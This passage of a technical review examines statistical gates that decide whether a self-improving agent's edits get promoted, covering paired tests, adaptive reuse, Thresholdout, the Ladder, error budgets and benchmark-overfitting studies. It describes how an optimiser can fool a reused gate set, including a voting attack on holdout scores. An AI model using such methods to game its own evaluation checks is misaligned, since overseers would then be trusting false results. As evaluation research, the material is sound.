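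Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. It needs two further choices. One is how often the gate may pass a candidate that is no better, here 5%. The other is how often it should pass one with the stated gain, here 80%, which statisticians call the *power* of the test. For a one-sided test, the corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.1975}{0.05^2} \approx 490$$

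In a typical result on 490 tasks, the candidate would have about 61 wins and 37 losses. Comparing average scores from two separate sets of tasks would require about 1,160 tasks for each version, assuming true rates of 60% and 65%. The paired comparison therefore needs less than half as many tasks per version, but 490 is still more than twice the size of the largest gate set among the systems described so far, and many of those sets had fewer than 40 tasks.

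The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the size of the gain. With the same share of changed outcomes, detecting a ten-point gain takes about 120 tasks, and a two-point gain about 3,100. The number also depends on how many other outcomes the edit changes, so a narrow edit is easier to test than a complete rewrite with the same average benefit. If only 10% of tasks change outcome, about 240 tasks are enough to detect a five-point gain, because fewer losses obscure the wins.

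### SAGE: a gate built on the paired test

Wang and colleagues turned the paired test into a gate called SAGE and put it in place of SkillOpt's plain rule. SAGE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and promotes the candidate only if it meets three conditions:

- The weighted gain $w - \lambda\ell$ is positive, where $\lambda \geq 1$ sets how many wins are needed to make up for one loss.
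- The p-value is below a chosen level $\alpha$.
- The share of the incumbent's solved tasks that the candidate breaks is no more than a cap $\tau$.

The weight also changes the coin in the test. Let $q$ be the probability that a changed task is a win. The expected weighted gain per changed task is $q - \lambda(1-q)$, which is positive exactly when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is one half, as in the ordinary test. With $\lambda = 2$ it is two thirds, so SAGE compares the wins with tosses of a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. An edit with no losses then needs eight wins instead of five to get a p-value below 0.05. The cap limits damage even when an edit has many wins. An edit that broke three of the spreadsheet incumbent's 22 solved tasks would have a regression share of 13.6%. Setting $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ all to 1 reproduces the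 plain gate.

The p-value formula printed in Wang and colleagues' paper has a mistake. They write $\Pr[\text{Bin}(m, q_\lambda) > w]$, with $q_\lambda$ for the threshold, where the standard test has $\geq$. The difference matters a lot on small sets. A binomial count can never exceed $m$, so the printed formula gives $p = 0$ whenever all $m$ changed outcomes are wins. A gate coded from it would approve a change after a single win with no losses, at any significance level. It is probably a misprint, because Wang and colleagues also say that the formula gives $p = 1$ when no outcome changes and reduces to the exact McNemar test when $\lambda = 1$, and both are true only with $\geq$.

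Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's gate on five benchmarks and four models, using the same optimiser, the same number of proposed edits and equal token costs. They define the regression rate as the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. With DeepSeek-V4 as the model, the results were:

| Benchmark | Regression rate, plain gate | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, plain gate | Final score, SAGE |
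|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% | 0.0% | 34.15 | 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0.0% | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA | 42.8% | 0.0% | 32.93 | 45.12 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 72.92 |

The other three models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6, showed the same pattern. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. Most of that gain came from the paired comparison, which penalises losses. A version with the paired comparison but no significance test gained 6.20 points, and the test added the other 2.53.

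A consistent lead across 20 combinations is unlikely to be luck, but the size of the gains is much less certain. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, no gate-set sizes and no values for $\lambda$, $\alpha$ or $\tau$. Eight of the ten DeepSeek-V4 scores above, all except those for ALFWorld, are exact multiples of 1/82, which suggests that each of those tests had 82 tasks. If so, the 14.63-point gain on LiveMath equals 12 more tasks solved, and the gain on SearchQA equals two more.

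It is also odd that enough edits passed such a strict gate. SkillOpt's default split would leave about 18 gate tasks for LiveMath. On those, an edit with no losses would have to raise the score by at least 28 points in one step to pass the standard test at the 5% level. Perhaps the gate sets were larger or $\alpha$ was looser. The software may also have used the strict inequality. In that case, SAGE on small sets would have accepted almost any edit with some wins and no losses, which might be a good rule but is not a significance test.

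### Running the same test again

The high regression rates under the plain gate may also overstate the harm. An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same skill, and a paired comparison counts that as a loss. Sida Wang's Beta model gives a rough idea of how often to expect this. If a system's pass rate is $p$, a second run should fail a share $(1-p)/2$ of the tasks that the first run solved. For a pass rate of 34%, like the plain gate's on LiveMath, that comes to 33%, nearly all of the reported 36.5%. The model is only a guide, since it predicts about 17% for ALFWorld, where the reported rate was 2.5%. But the agent probably never solved some of the apparently broken tasks reliably.

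*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this kind of variation in coding agents by running six configurations ten times each on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, still left a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' power analysis found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

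Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, and it should help gates more than most other tests, because the candidate is usually a slightly edited copy of the incumbent. Sida Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and found that the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from the attempts. Rerunning the same tasks can then help nearly as much as collecting new ones. For less similar systems, reruns stop helping sooner. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers would lower it only a little further, because the noise from the choice of questions remains.

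SkillSpec builds repetition into the gate. In each round, its optimiser writes several complete candidate skills, some to repair failures and others to preserve what works, simplify the text or rewrite it. The agent tries each candidate and the incumbent on the same gate tasks, and the two candidates with the best balance of wins over losses go through further paired runs. For most models, this made three runs in all. To pass, a candidate needs a net gain of at least three tasks across the runs and no net loss in any single run.

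The rule is much looser than a significance test. On 140 gate tasks where 20% of outcomes change by chance, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent avoids a net loss in about 54% of runs. A finalist has already done well in the first run, which counts towards the total, so it needs only two more runs without a net loss. If it is only as good as the incumbent, it will manage both about 29% of the time. On the same assumptions, a finalist with a real five-point gain will do so about 85% of the time. The three-task requirement amounts to 0.7 points over three runs of 140 tasks, but 5.6 points over three runs of 18.

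Chen and colleagues report that skills from this gated phase scored an average of 3.4 points higher than SkillOpt's across six benchmarks and four models. SkillSpec also proposes more varied candidates than SkillOpt does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. A second phase, which reorganises the finished skill, increased the lead to 6.5 points. This phase used the plain rule again, with one run per candidate, and produced the two revisions with nearly equal wins and losses.

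### What a strict gate throws away

A test that rarely accepts a lucky candidate will also reject many good ones. On a gate set of 40 tasks, with 20% of outcomes changing, the chances of promotion are roughly as follows:

| Candidate's true effect | Plain rule | Paired test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 19% | 0.3% |
| No difference | 43% | 2% |
| 5 points better | 70% | 9% |

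The paired test blocks nearly all the useless and harmful edits, but it also rejects ten out of every eleven real five-point improvements.

An experiment in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows both sides of this trade-off. Small language models solved school mathematics problems under instructions that included one deliberately harmful line, which the optimiser could remove. The gate used 40 problems, and each accepted change was then checked on 120 fresh ones. Under the plain rule, 42% of the accepted changes brought no improvement with one model, and 30% with another. A paired test accepted only the removal of the harmful line. It lost no accuracy by being stricter, because removing the line raised scores by more than 50 points, a gain large enough for any test to detect. ZayxShawn then planted a milder line, whose removal was worth about 18 points. PACE's own gate, a paired test that can stop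 early, gained 14 points on average, while the plain rule gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

Most edits to a working skill probably change the score by much less than 18 points, and for those the case for a stricter gate depends on what the optimiser tends to propose. Promoting an edit with no effect doesn't lower the score, though it adds text and makes the skill harder to understand. If every edit either gains or loses five points, the chances in the table imply that the paired test gives a better expected score than the plain rule only when harmful edits outnumber helpful ones by more than about three to one. A team with a good optimiser and an easy way to undo changes might reasonably choose the plain rule. The case for the paired test is stronger if a bad edit could do much more harm than a good one does good, or if later edits will build on the one being tested.

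## Why does repeated use mislead a gate, and which rules limit the damage?

The paired test works for a single candidate developed without any information from the gate tasks. In a self-improving loop, only the first candidate meets that condition. The optimiser learns whether the first candidate passed, uses that result to write a second, and submits the new candidate to the same tasks. The fiftieth candidate depends on 49 earlier results. Researchers call this *adaptive reuse*, and it can make the gate's results misleading even if the optimiser never sees the tasks.

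Suppose the 40 spreadsheet tasks happen to include more date calculations than accountants' real work does. A rule that helps with dates and slightly hurts everything else passes the gate. The optimiser's next proposals also favour dates, and they pass too. A fresh draw of tasks would probably not have the same imbalance, but reusing the same 40 rewards date-focused rules every time.

### Candidates fixed in advance

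Testing many candidates does only modest harm if somebody writes them all down before seeing any results. For one such candidate, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that its score on $n$ tasks differs from its true rate by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ candidates, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, add up the $k$ probabilities:

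$$\Pr[\text{any score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \leq 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 tasks and 50 candidates, every score is within 2.8 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. With 5,000 candidates, the margin is only 3.5 points, because the error for $k$ candidates and $n$ tasks grows as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, and $\log k$ grows slowly.

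The calculation no longer holds when earlier test results shape later candidates. The list of 50 is then not fixed, because the fiftieth candidate could be any of a huge number, depending on the first 49 results. In the worst case, the error grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$, so running a hundred times as many tests can make the error ten times as large.

### A majority vote of random guessers

A simple attack shows how this can happen. An attacker faces 100 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers and generates 25 sets of answers by tossing a coin for every question. For each set, the gate reports only whether more than half the answers are right. The attacker keeps the sets that pass, flips every answer in the sets that don't, and then combines all 25 by majority vote.

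The vote gets just over 65% of the 100 questions right, on average. On new questions it gets 50%, because nobody involved knows anything.

Each guesser's score differs from 50 by about four questions, by luck. Flipping the answers of those who score below 50 turns every difference into an advantage, so the average guesser is then right on about 54% of the questions. The vote combines 25 of these small advantages. With $k$ guessers and $n$ questions, it beats chance by about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$ while the gain is small, which is 0.16 for 25 guessers and 100 questions.

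The best of the 25 guessers would score about 60%. With 100 guessers, the best one would score about 62.5%, but the vote would score about 79% because it uses all the lucky results instead of just one.

This is a slight variant of Blum and Hardt's attack, which drops the poor guessers instead of flipping them. They ran it against the scoring method of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, using 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. Without using any information about which labels counted, the attack badly distorted the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

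An optimiser can do something similar without being hostile. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common procedure on pure noise. The data had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to its label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier by voting. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst had used the held-out set only to double-check each attribute, which sounds like good practice. A loop that keeps every prompt edit that passes the gate and combines them in one prompt has much the same structure.

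### Counting what a gate can reveal

A gate can limit the damage by revealing less. If it returns only accept or reject, the gate set can affect the next candidate only through the verdicts so far. If we also fix the optimiser's random choices in advance, each possible sequence of verdicts determines the next candidate. We can therefore list every candidate that could arise without looking at the gate tasks, and apply the earlier formula to the whole list.

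Suppose the loop makes 50 proposals and stops after five promotions. The number of verdict sequences with at most five acceptances is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{50}{j} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

which is also the number of versions that could ever face the gate, counting the starting one. Putting that number in place of $k$ gives a margin of 4.3 points for 5,000 tasks and 30 points for 100 tasks. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a held-out set and stops after a fixed number of yeses. A gate with a cap on promotions is almost exactly that.

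The same method shows what each kind of feedback costs over 50 proposals:

| What the optimiser learns | Margin, 5,000 tasks | Margin, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | ±2.8 points | ±19.5 points |
| Verdicts, at most five promotions | ±4.3 points | ±30 points |
| Verdicts, no cap on promotions | ±6.2 points | ±44 points |
| The mean score each time | ±20.5 points | no guarantee |

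The third row explains the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate. A sequence of $k$ free verdicts can produce $2^k$ histories, and the logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to $k$.

For a gate set of the usual size, these guarantees are almost useless. A margin of 30 points would hide nearly any change an optimiser might make, and comparing two scores can double the error. The margin is wide partly because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Even for one candidate on 100 tasks, it gives ±13.6 points, compared with about ±10 from the usual standard error. But the main reason is that the guarantees have to cover an optimiser that exploits every bit it receives. Real optimisers may do far less harm, though we can't tell from the theory how much less.

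The count also holds only if nothing else leaks. SkillOpt records rejected edits and their score drops, which puts it closer to the last row than the second.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a rule called Thresholdout, for people who want numbers back and not just verdicts. It holds both the training set and the held-out set. When the analyst submits a candidate, the rule works as follows:

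1. It computes the candidate's average score on each set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it reports the training score. The analyst learns only that the training score was about right.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

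The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Here the members are test items. If no answer depends much on any single item, the analyst can't fit the particular items in the set.

In the experiment on pure noise, Thresholdout's reported accuracy stayed within its tolerance of four points, and the classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. So, at least on 10,000 examples, the rule prevented overfitting without hiding real patterns.

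The required set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a large enough set can support a very large number of them. But with the constants in the proof, keeping 50 answers within five points of the truth, with a budget of five, requires about 25 million tasks. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use, and they used much weaker settings in their experiment. With those settings, the strict guarantee no longer applies.

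The rule is also less suited to learners whose training and held-out scores often disagree, because each disagreement uses some of its budget. Agents often do far better on the tasks they learned from, and one with a gap as large as the ungated RSEA agent's would use up the budget in a few rounds.

### The Ladder

Competitions usually need an accurate score only for the best entry so far, and Blum and Hardt found that this easier goal allows a much simpler rule, called the Ladder. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so a submission that is slightly better gets the same reply as one that is much worse.

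The proof counts histories again. If each improvement must be at least five points, there can be only about 20 of them, however many submissions arrive. To describe the whole history, it is enough to list when those improvements happened and what the scores were. The resulting error grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With the proof's constants, the Ladder's margin on a 5,000-task set is about 18 points for 50 submissions and only about 24 points for a million. The Ladder therefore works extremely well for large numbers of submissions, but its margin is wide even for 50. A gate that publishes no scores and caps its promotions has a narrower margin for 50 proposals.

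Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that calculates its step from the data. A new submission must beat the best so far by more than one standard error of the paired difference. The spreadsheet candidate, which solved 25 tasks against the incumbent's 22, would pass if it had three wins and no losses. With six wins and three losses, its lead would equal exactly one standard error and it would fail. Blum and Hardt call this version a heuristic because its test assumes independence, which adaptive submissions lack. It still performed well under their voting attack. The plain gate in SkillOpt is a Ladder with almost no step, since a lead of one task is enough to pass.

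Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why reuse sometimes does little harm in practice. People who act only on clear improvements unknowingly follow a similar rule.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee by adding noise to both the comparison and the published score. The Shaky Ladder's error shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many tasks instead of eight times as many. Hardt also proves that the noise is essential, because no rule whose published scores stay close to the observed ones can beat $n^{-1/3}$. Any further progress would also improve the best known methods for answering adaptive questions in general, which researchers had failed to do for years.

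### An error budget for the whole run

The rules so far control how accurate the scores are, but a gate's designer may care more about the chance that the loop ever promotes something useless. Testing each candidate at the 5% level, as SAGE does, does not control that chance. Over 50 useless candidates, the expected number of false promotions could reach 2.5, even with fresh tasks each time.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divide one error budget among all the tests in a run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Since nobody can supply such proofs for a language-model agent, Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence in their place. If the total budget is $\delta$, the $k$-th test may use

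$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These amounts add up to at most $\delta$ however long the run lasts, because each fraction $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ equals $\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$ and neighbouring terms cancel. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test gets 0.025, the tenth about 0.00045 and the fiftieth about 0.00002. The chance of any false promotion during the entire run is then at most 5%.

The drawback is that later improvements must pass a much stricter test. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, which allowed up to 512 observations, a modest real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at the ordinary 5% significance level and a 4.6% chance at the level set for the tenth test.

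Their simulations show that this trade isn't always worthwhile. In 2,000 simulated runs of a numerical problem, a loop that relied on eight quick comparisons made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted gate made none and produced a slightly better system, but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every candidate at a flat 5% level also made no false promotions there, used fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate, and produced a marginally better system. In four synthetic settings, the budget cut the share of runs with a false promotion from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but the final system was worse in all four. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes with no effect, so the budget isn't worthwhile for a loop whose mistakes are mostly harmless.

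A bigger limitation is that the guarantee requires each test to be valid for a candidate chosen in light of everything that came before, which in practice means new evidence each time. Wu and colleagues get it by drawing images at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of about 50,000, so the draws are new even when an image has been used before. In their demonstration, an image classifier passed its first test with 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and the next candidate failed with 401 wins and 405 losses.

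The result applies only to accuracy on that pool, not to images in general. This limit hardly matters with 50,000 images, but it matters a great deal with 40 tasks. Repeated draws from those 40 would eventually show, with near certainty, that a candidate is better on them, but it would be just as doubtful as before whether the candidate is better at spreadsheets in general.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

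Repetition can also occur within a single test. A team might check the results after 20 tasks, see a promising trend, run 20 more and check again. An ordinary significance test allows only one look, at a sample size fixed beforehand, so stopping at the first good result makes false positives more common. *Anytime-valid* tests allow the team to check repeatedly and stop at any point.

In PACE, ZayxShawn treats the test as a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on each task where the candidate's outcome differs from the incumbent's. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth is not expected to grow, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This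 limit on wrong promotions holds no matter when anyone checks the results.

Being free to look at the results during the test means that a candidate needs more wins to pass. With no losses, it needs eight wins to reach a wealth of 20, compared with five wins in the fixed-size test. Five wins and three losses leave a wealth of 0.95, slightly below its starting value.

Even this limited protection can help, as one of ZayxShawn's experiments shows. Small language models rewrote their own prompts under conditions that offered no real improvement, and their answers varied randomly between runs. PACE made almost no changes, while the plain rule made 13 to 21 per run. Of the plain rule's changes, 72% to 100% brought no benefit, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

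PACE's guarantee covers each candidate separately and assumes that wins and losses are fair bets for a useless candidate. The bets may not be fair if earlier answers from the same tasks shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats the effect of reuse across a run as something to measure, since the theorem does not settle it.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, combines this type of test with Wu and colleagues' shrinking budget. Both versions of an agent attempt the same tasks with matched random seeds, and the gate computes a lower bound on the candidate's gain. It then subtracts a correction for the possibility that the edit changes what the agent encounters in use. Each component has a published proof, but Sengupta says nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent writes its own proposals. Sengupta left this gate out of the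 live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so those experiments don't test how well it works.

### Putting the count and the test together

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, join the two ideas, testing pairs of results and counting possible histories. Their gate, REUSE, returns only its promotion decisions and applies the exact sign test to each candidate. It divides the error budget among all the comparisons that could arise under any history. At round $t$, after $p$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison may use

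$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways $p$ promotions could have fallen among the earlier rounds. The powers of $K$ count the possible winners of those promotions and the candidates now competing. This is the only rule here to guarantee, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, that every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the wider range of tasks, even though the gate used the same set throughout.

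The table shows how many wins a candidate with no losses needs, with one candidate per round and a total error of 5%:

| Proposal | Every test at 5% | Budget of Wu and colleagues | REUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 10th, after 2 promotions | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 50th, after 5 promotions | 5 | 16 | 42 |

No candidate can meet the last entry on a gate set of 40 tasks, because even one that solved all 40 when the incumbent solved none would be rejected. Reliably detecting a five-point gain at that stage takes about 4,800 tasks if 20% of outcomes change, according to the formula in Sun and colleagues.

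Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in a live loop. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that predicts forest cover from map data. They measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples. With a gate set of 2,000 examples, the results over 30 runs were:

| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
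| Keep the best-scoring change | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Paired test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% split equally over all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE did as well as the plain rule with a quarter as many promotions, none of them false. About one in five of the plain rule's promotions was false, but these did no measurable harm. The final score on the gate set overstated the plain rule's gain by only 0.43 points.

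The experiment also provides little evidence about adaptive reuse in particular. The equal split does not account for reuse, and it made no false promotions either. REUSE probably beat it because its first-round allowance is 50 times larger, and a weak starting program has the most to gain in the first rounds. A loop that begins with a well-tuned agent and looks for small gains late in the run would lose that advantage.

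### Buying new tasks

The other remedy is to replace the tasks. The guarantee in Cai, Zhang and colleagues' *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires new reference data after every adopted edit. Their gate estimates how much an edit gains on tasks the agent fails and how much it changes results on tasks the agent already solves. It accepts the edit only if the gain outweighs the largest loss those changes could imply, after allowing for error in the estimates. For example, if an agent fails 40% of its tasks and an edit may shift results on the other 60% by five points on average, gains on the failed tasks must add more than three points to the overall score. The gains add up over a run if the error probabilities of all the steps stay within one total, as in Wu and colleagues' budget.

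One consequence is a ceiling on the agent's score. As the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining possible gain becomes smaller than the loss the gate has to allow for, so the gate can't approve any more edits. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each edit's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, raises the ceiling, but confirming smaller gains can take more evaluation.

In software engineering, continuous integration means running automatic tests whenever a developer submits a change, called a commit. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts this practice to trained models. The developer specifies a condition the model must meet, such as a minimum accuracy, along with a margin of error, a required reliability and the number of commits planned. Before the first commit, the system calculates how large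 the test set must be.

The number of examples a test set needs depends on what developers learn while using it. For 32 commits, a one-sided margin of five points and 99% reliability, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,600 examples if the results go to someone other than the developer. If the developer sees every verdict, there are $2^{32}$ possible histories of passes and failures, and the set needs about 5,400 examples. Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise in which the developer sees every verdict but the set is retired at the first pass. Until then, the only possible history is an unbroken run of failures, so 1,600 examples are enough.

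The compromise suits a promotion gate well. If a run tests 50 proposals, allows a 5% chance of any false promotion, and aims for an 80% chance of catching a real five-point gain when 20% of outcomes change, each test must run at the 0.1% level, which takes about 1,200 tasks. Replacing the gate set after every promotion would take about 6,000 tasks for five promotions, while replacing it after every proposal would take about 60,000. Keeping a single set under REUSE would take roughly 4,800, with a lower chance of catching the gain, so reuse saves less than one might expect.

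Renggli and colleagues further reduce the number of labels needed by exploiting the fact that successive models usually agree on most examples. For common conditions, they report needing up to a hundred times fewer labels. Testing narrow edits to one agent should require fewer labels for the same reason.

### When "no worse than before" adds up

Some gates accept a change even if it is slightly worse than the current version, as long as the loss is within a set tolerance. This is sensible for one update, such as a cheaper model with about the same accuracy. Over many updates, the small losses can add up, as they could under the chip-scripting agent's gate. Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*, from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

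Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem in medical software that learns from new patients (*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*). In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies that didn't control errors across the whole sequence. Policies that capped the number or proportion of bad approvals limited bio-creep and still let most useful updates through. Wu and colleagues cite this work as a main forerunner of their own. They note that Feng and colleagues had already identified the main weakness of these policies, which is that they lose power to approve anything once the error allowance runs low.

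Collecting new patient data for every update is expensive, so *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes procedures for reusing test data. Splitting the error budget equally across tests wastes much of it when most updates are good and each resembles the last. The procedures pass an approved update's share of the budget on to later tests and account for the similarity between versions. In the paper's experiments, the procedures approved substantially more beneficial updates while keeping the error rate under control.

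Self-improving agents can drift in the same way even under a strict error budget. Sengupta's gate accepts edits whose lower bound is slightly below zero, so the budget limits how often the gate makes a mistake but does not rule out a slow decline.

A 2022 law allows the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device, and updates that follow the plan need no new application. Under guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan for AI software describes the intended changes, the methods for testing and releasing them, and their expected risks and benefits. The manufacturer proposes the tests and the standard for passing them, and the agency reviews both in advance.

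The law also prevents one form of bio-creep. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one, and a new device may be compared only with the version of the existing device that was authorised before any planned updates. Similarly, an agent's gate can test every candidate against a fixed early version as well as the incumbent, though this requires a second comparison for each decision.

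## How much overfitting to reused sets has been observed?

In the worst case, a few dozen rounds of feedback can make a held-out score meaningless. In practice, researchers have found almost no overfitting on image benchmarks that the whole field shared for years, but severe overfitting in agents that trained on their own test examples. Much of the difference seems to come from the size of the set and how much of it the optimiser had access to.

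### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade comparing models on the same test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images.

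The models' relative scores suggest that overfitting did not cause this drop, despite its size. Suppose one model scored 70% on the old images and a later one scored 75%. If the later model's lead came from years of tuning to those images, most of it should disappear on new ones. If the new images are simply harder, both scores should fall and the lead should remain. Recht and colleagues found that leads on the old images carried over to the new ones, and were even somewhat larger. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had not caused the drop.

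For a gate, the ranking matters more than the score, because an error that affects every version equally doesn't change which one ranks highest. But the models in this study differed by tens of points, so the result doesn't show that the old images could be used to identify the better of two nearly equal models. A gate has to make that distinction when it tests a small edit to a working agent.

Kaggle competitions allow a more direct check. During a competition, entrants see a public ranking based on one part of the test data and can keep submitting new entries in response. The final ranking uses another part, on which they have had no feedback. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Overfitting was possible, since Blum and Hardt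 had fooled Kaggle's scoring with random labels. But entrants had a good reason to avoid it, because the final ranking decides who wins, whereas an optimiser that only has to raise its gate score has no such reason.

### Why years of reuse did so little harm

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some of them apply to agents' gates better than others.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out that the models people submit tend to make similar predictions. When two models agree on most images, chance affects their scores in mostly the same way, so the difference between the scores is less noisy. For example, if one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.14 points. Successive versions of a skill are similar too, but on 40 tasks with 20% of outcomes changing, the standard error is still about 7 points.

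Having more possible answers per question also reduces overfitting, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019. The voting attack combines many small pieces of luck, and there is less luck to combine when a random guess is almost never right. On 50,000 questions, a random guesser's score typically varies by about 0.22 percentage points with two possible answers and about 0.014 with 1,000. Most agent tasks are also nearly impossible to solve by guessing, though luck still affects individual attempts.

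A third explanation, which Arora and Zhang developed in 2021, is that successful methods have short descriptions. Researchers may have seen thousands of test scores, but the method they end up with is often a brief list of choices, such as the network type, optimiser and training schedule. If an expert who had never seen any of the scores could rebuild the model from a few lines, then the model can contain no more information about the test set than those lines do. Because the number of short descriptions is limited, the formula for candidates fixed in advance can cover all of them at once.

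### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

This explanation is hard to test on human researchers, because they can't forget the scores they have seen. An AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier runs. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to test the explanation on eight datasets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Five were used for classification (census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The other three were used for generating images, modelling text, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

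The experiment used three agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received the model's mean score on the gate set, for up to several hundred rounds. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read its logs and wrote a message of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the reproducer, received only this message and the training data, and had to train a model without feedback from the gate set. For the film reviews, one 64-token message named a pretrained model, an optimiser, a learning rate and a few other settings.

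The reproducer passed if its model's gate score came within 5% of the explorer's. It passed at 38 of 41 checkpoints with 32 tokens, and at the same number with 64. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, a text-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual settings performed just as well when compressed to 16 tokens, but much worse with eight. The explorers' scores on the gate set also stayed close to their scores on the sealed set on all eight datasets.

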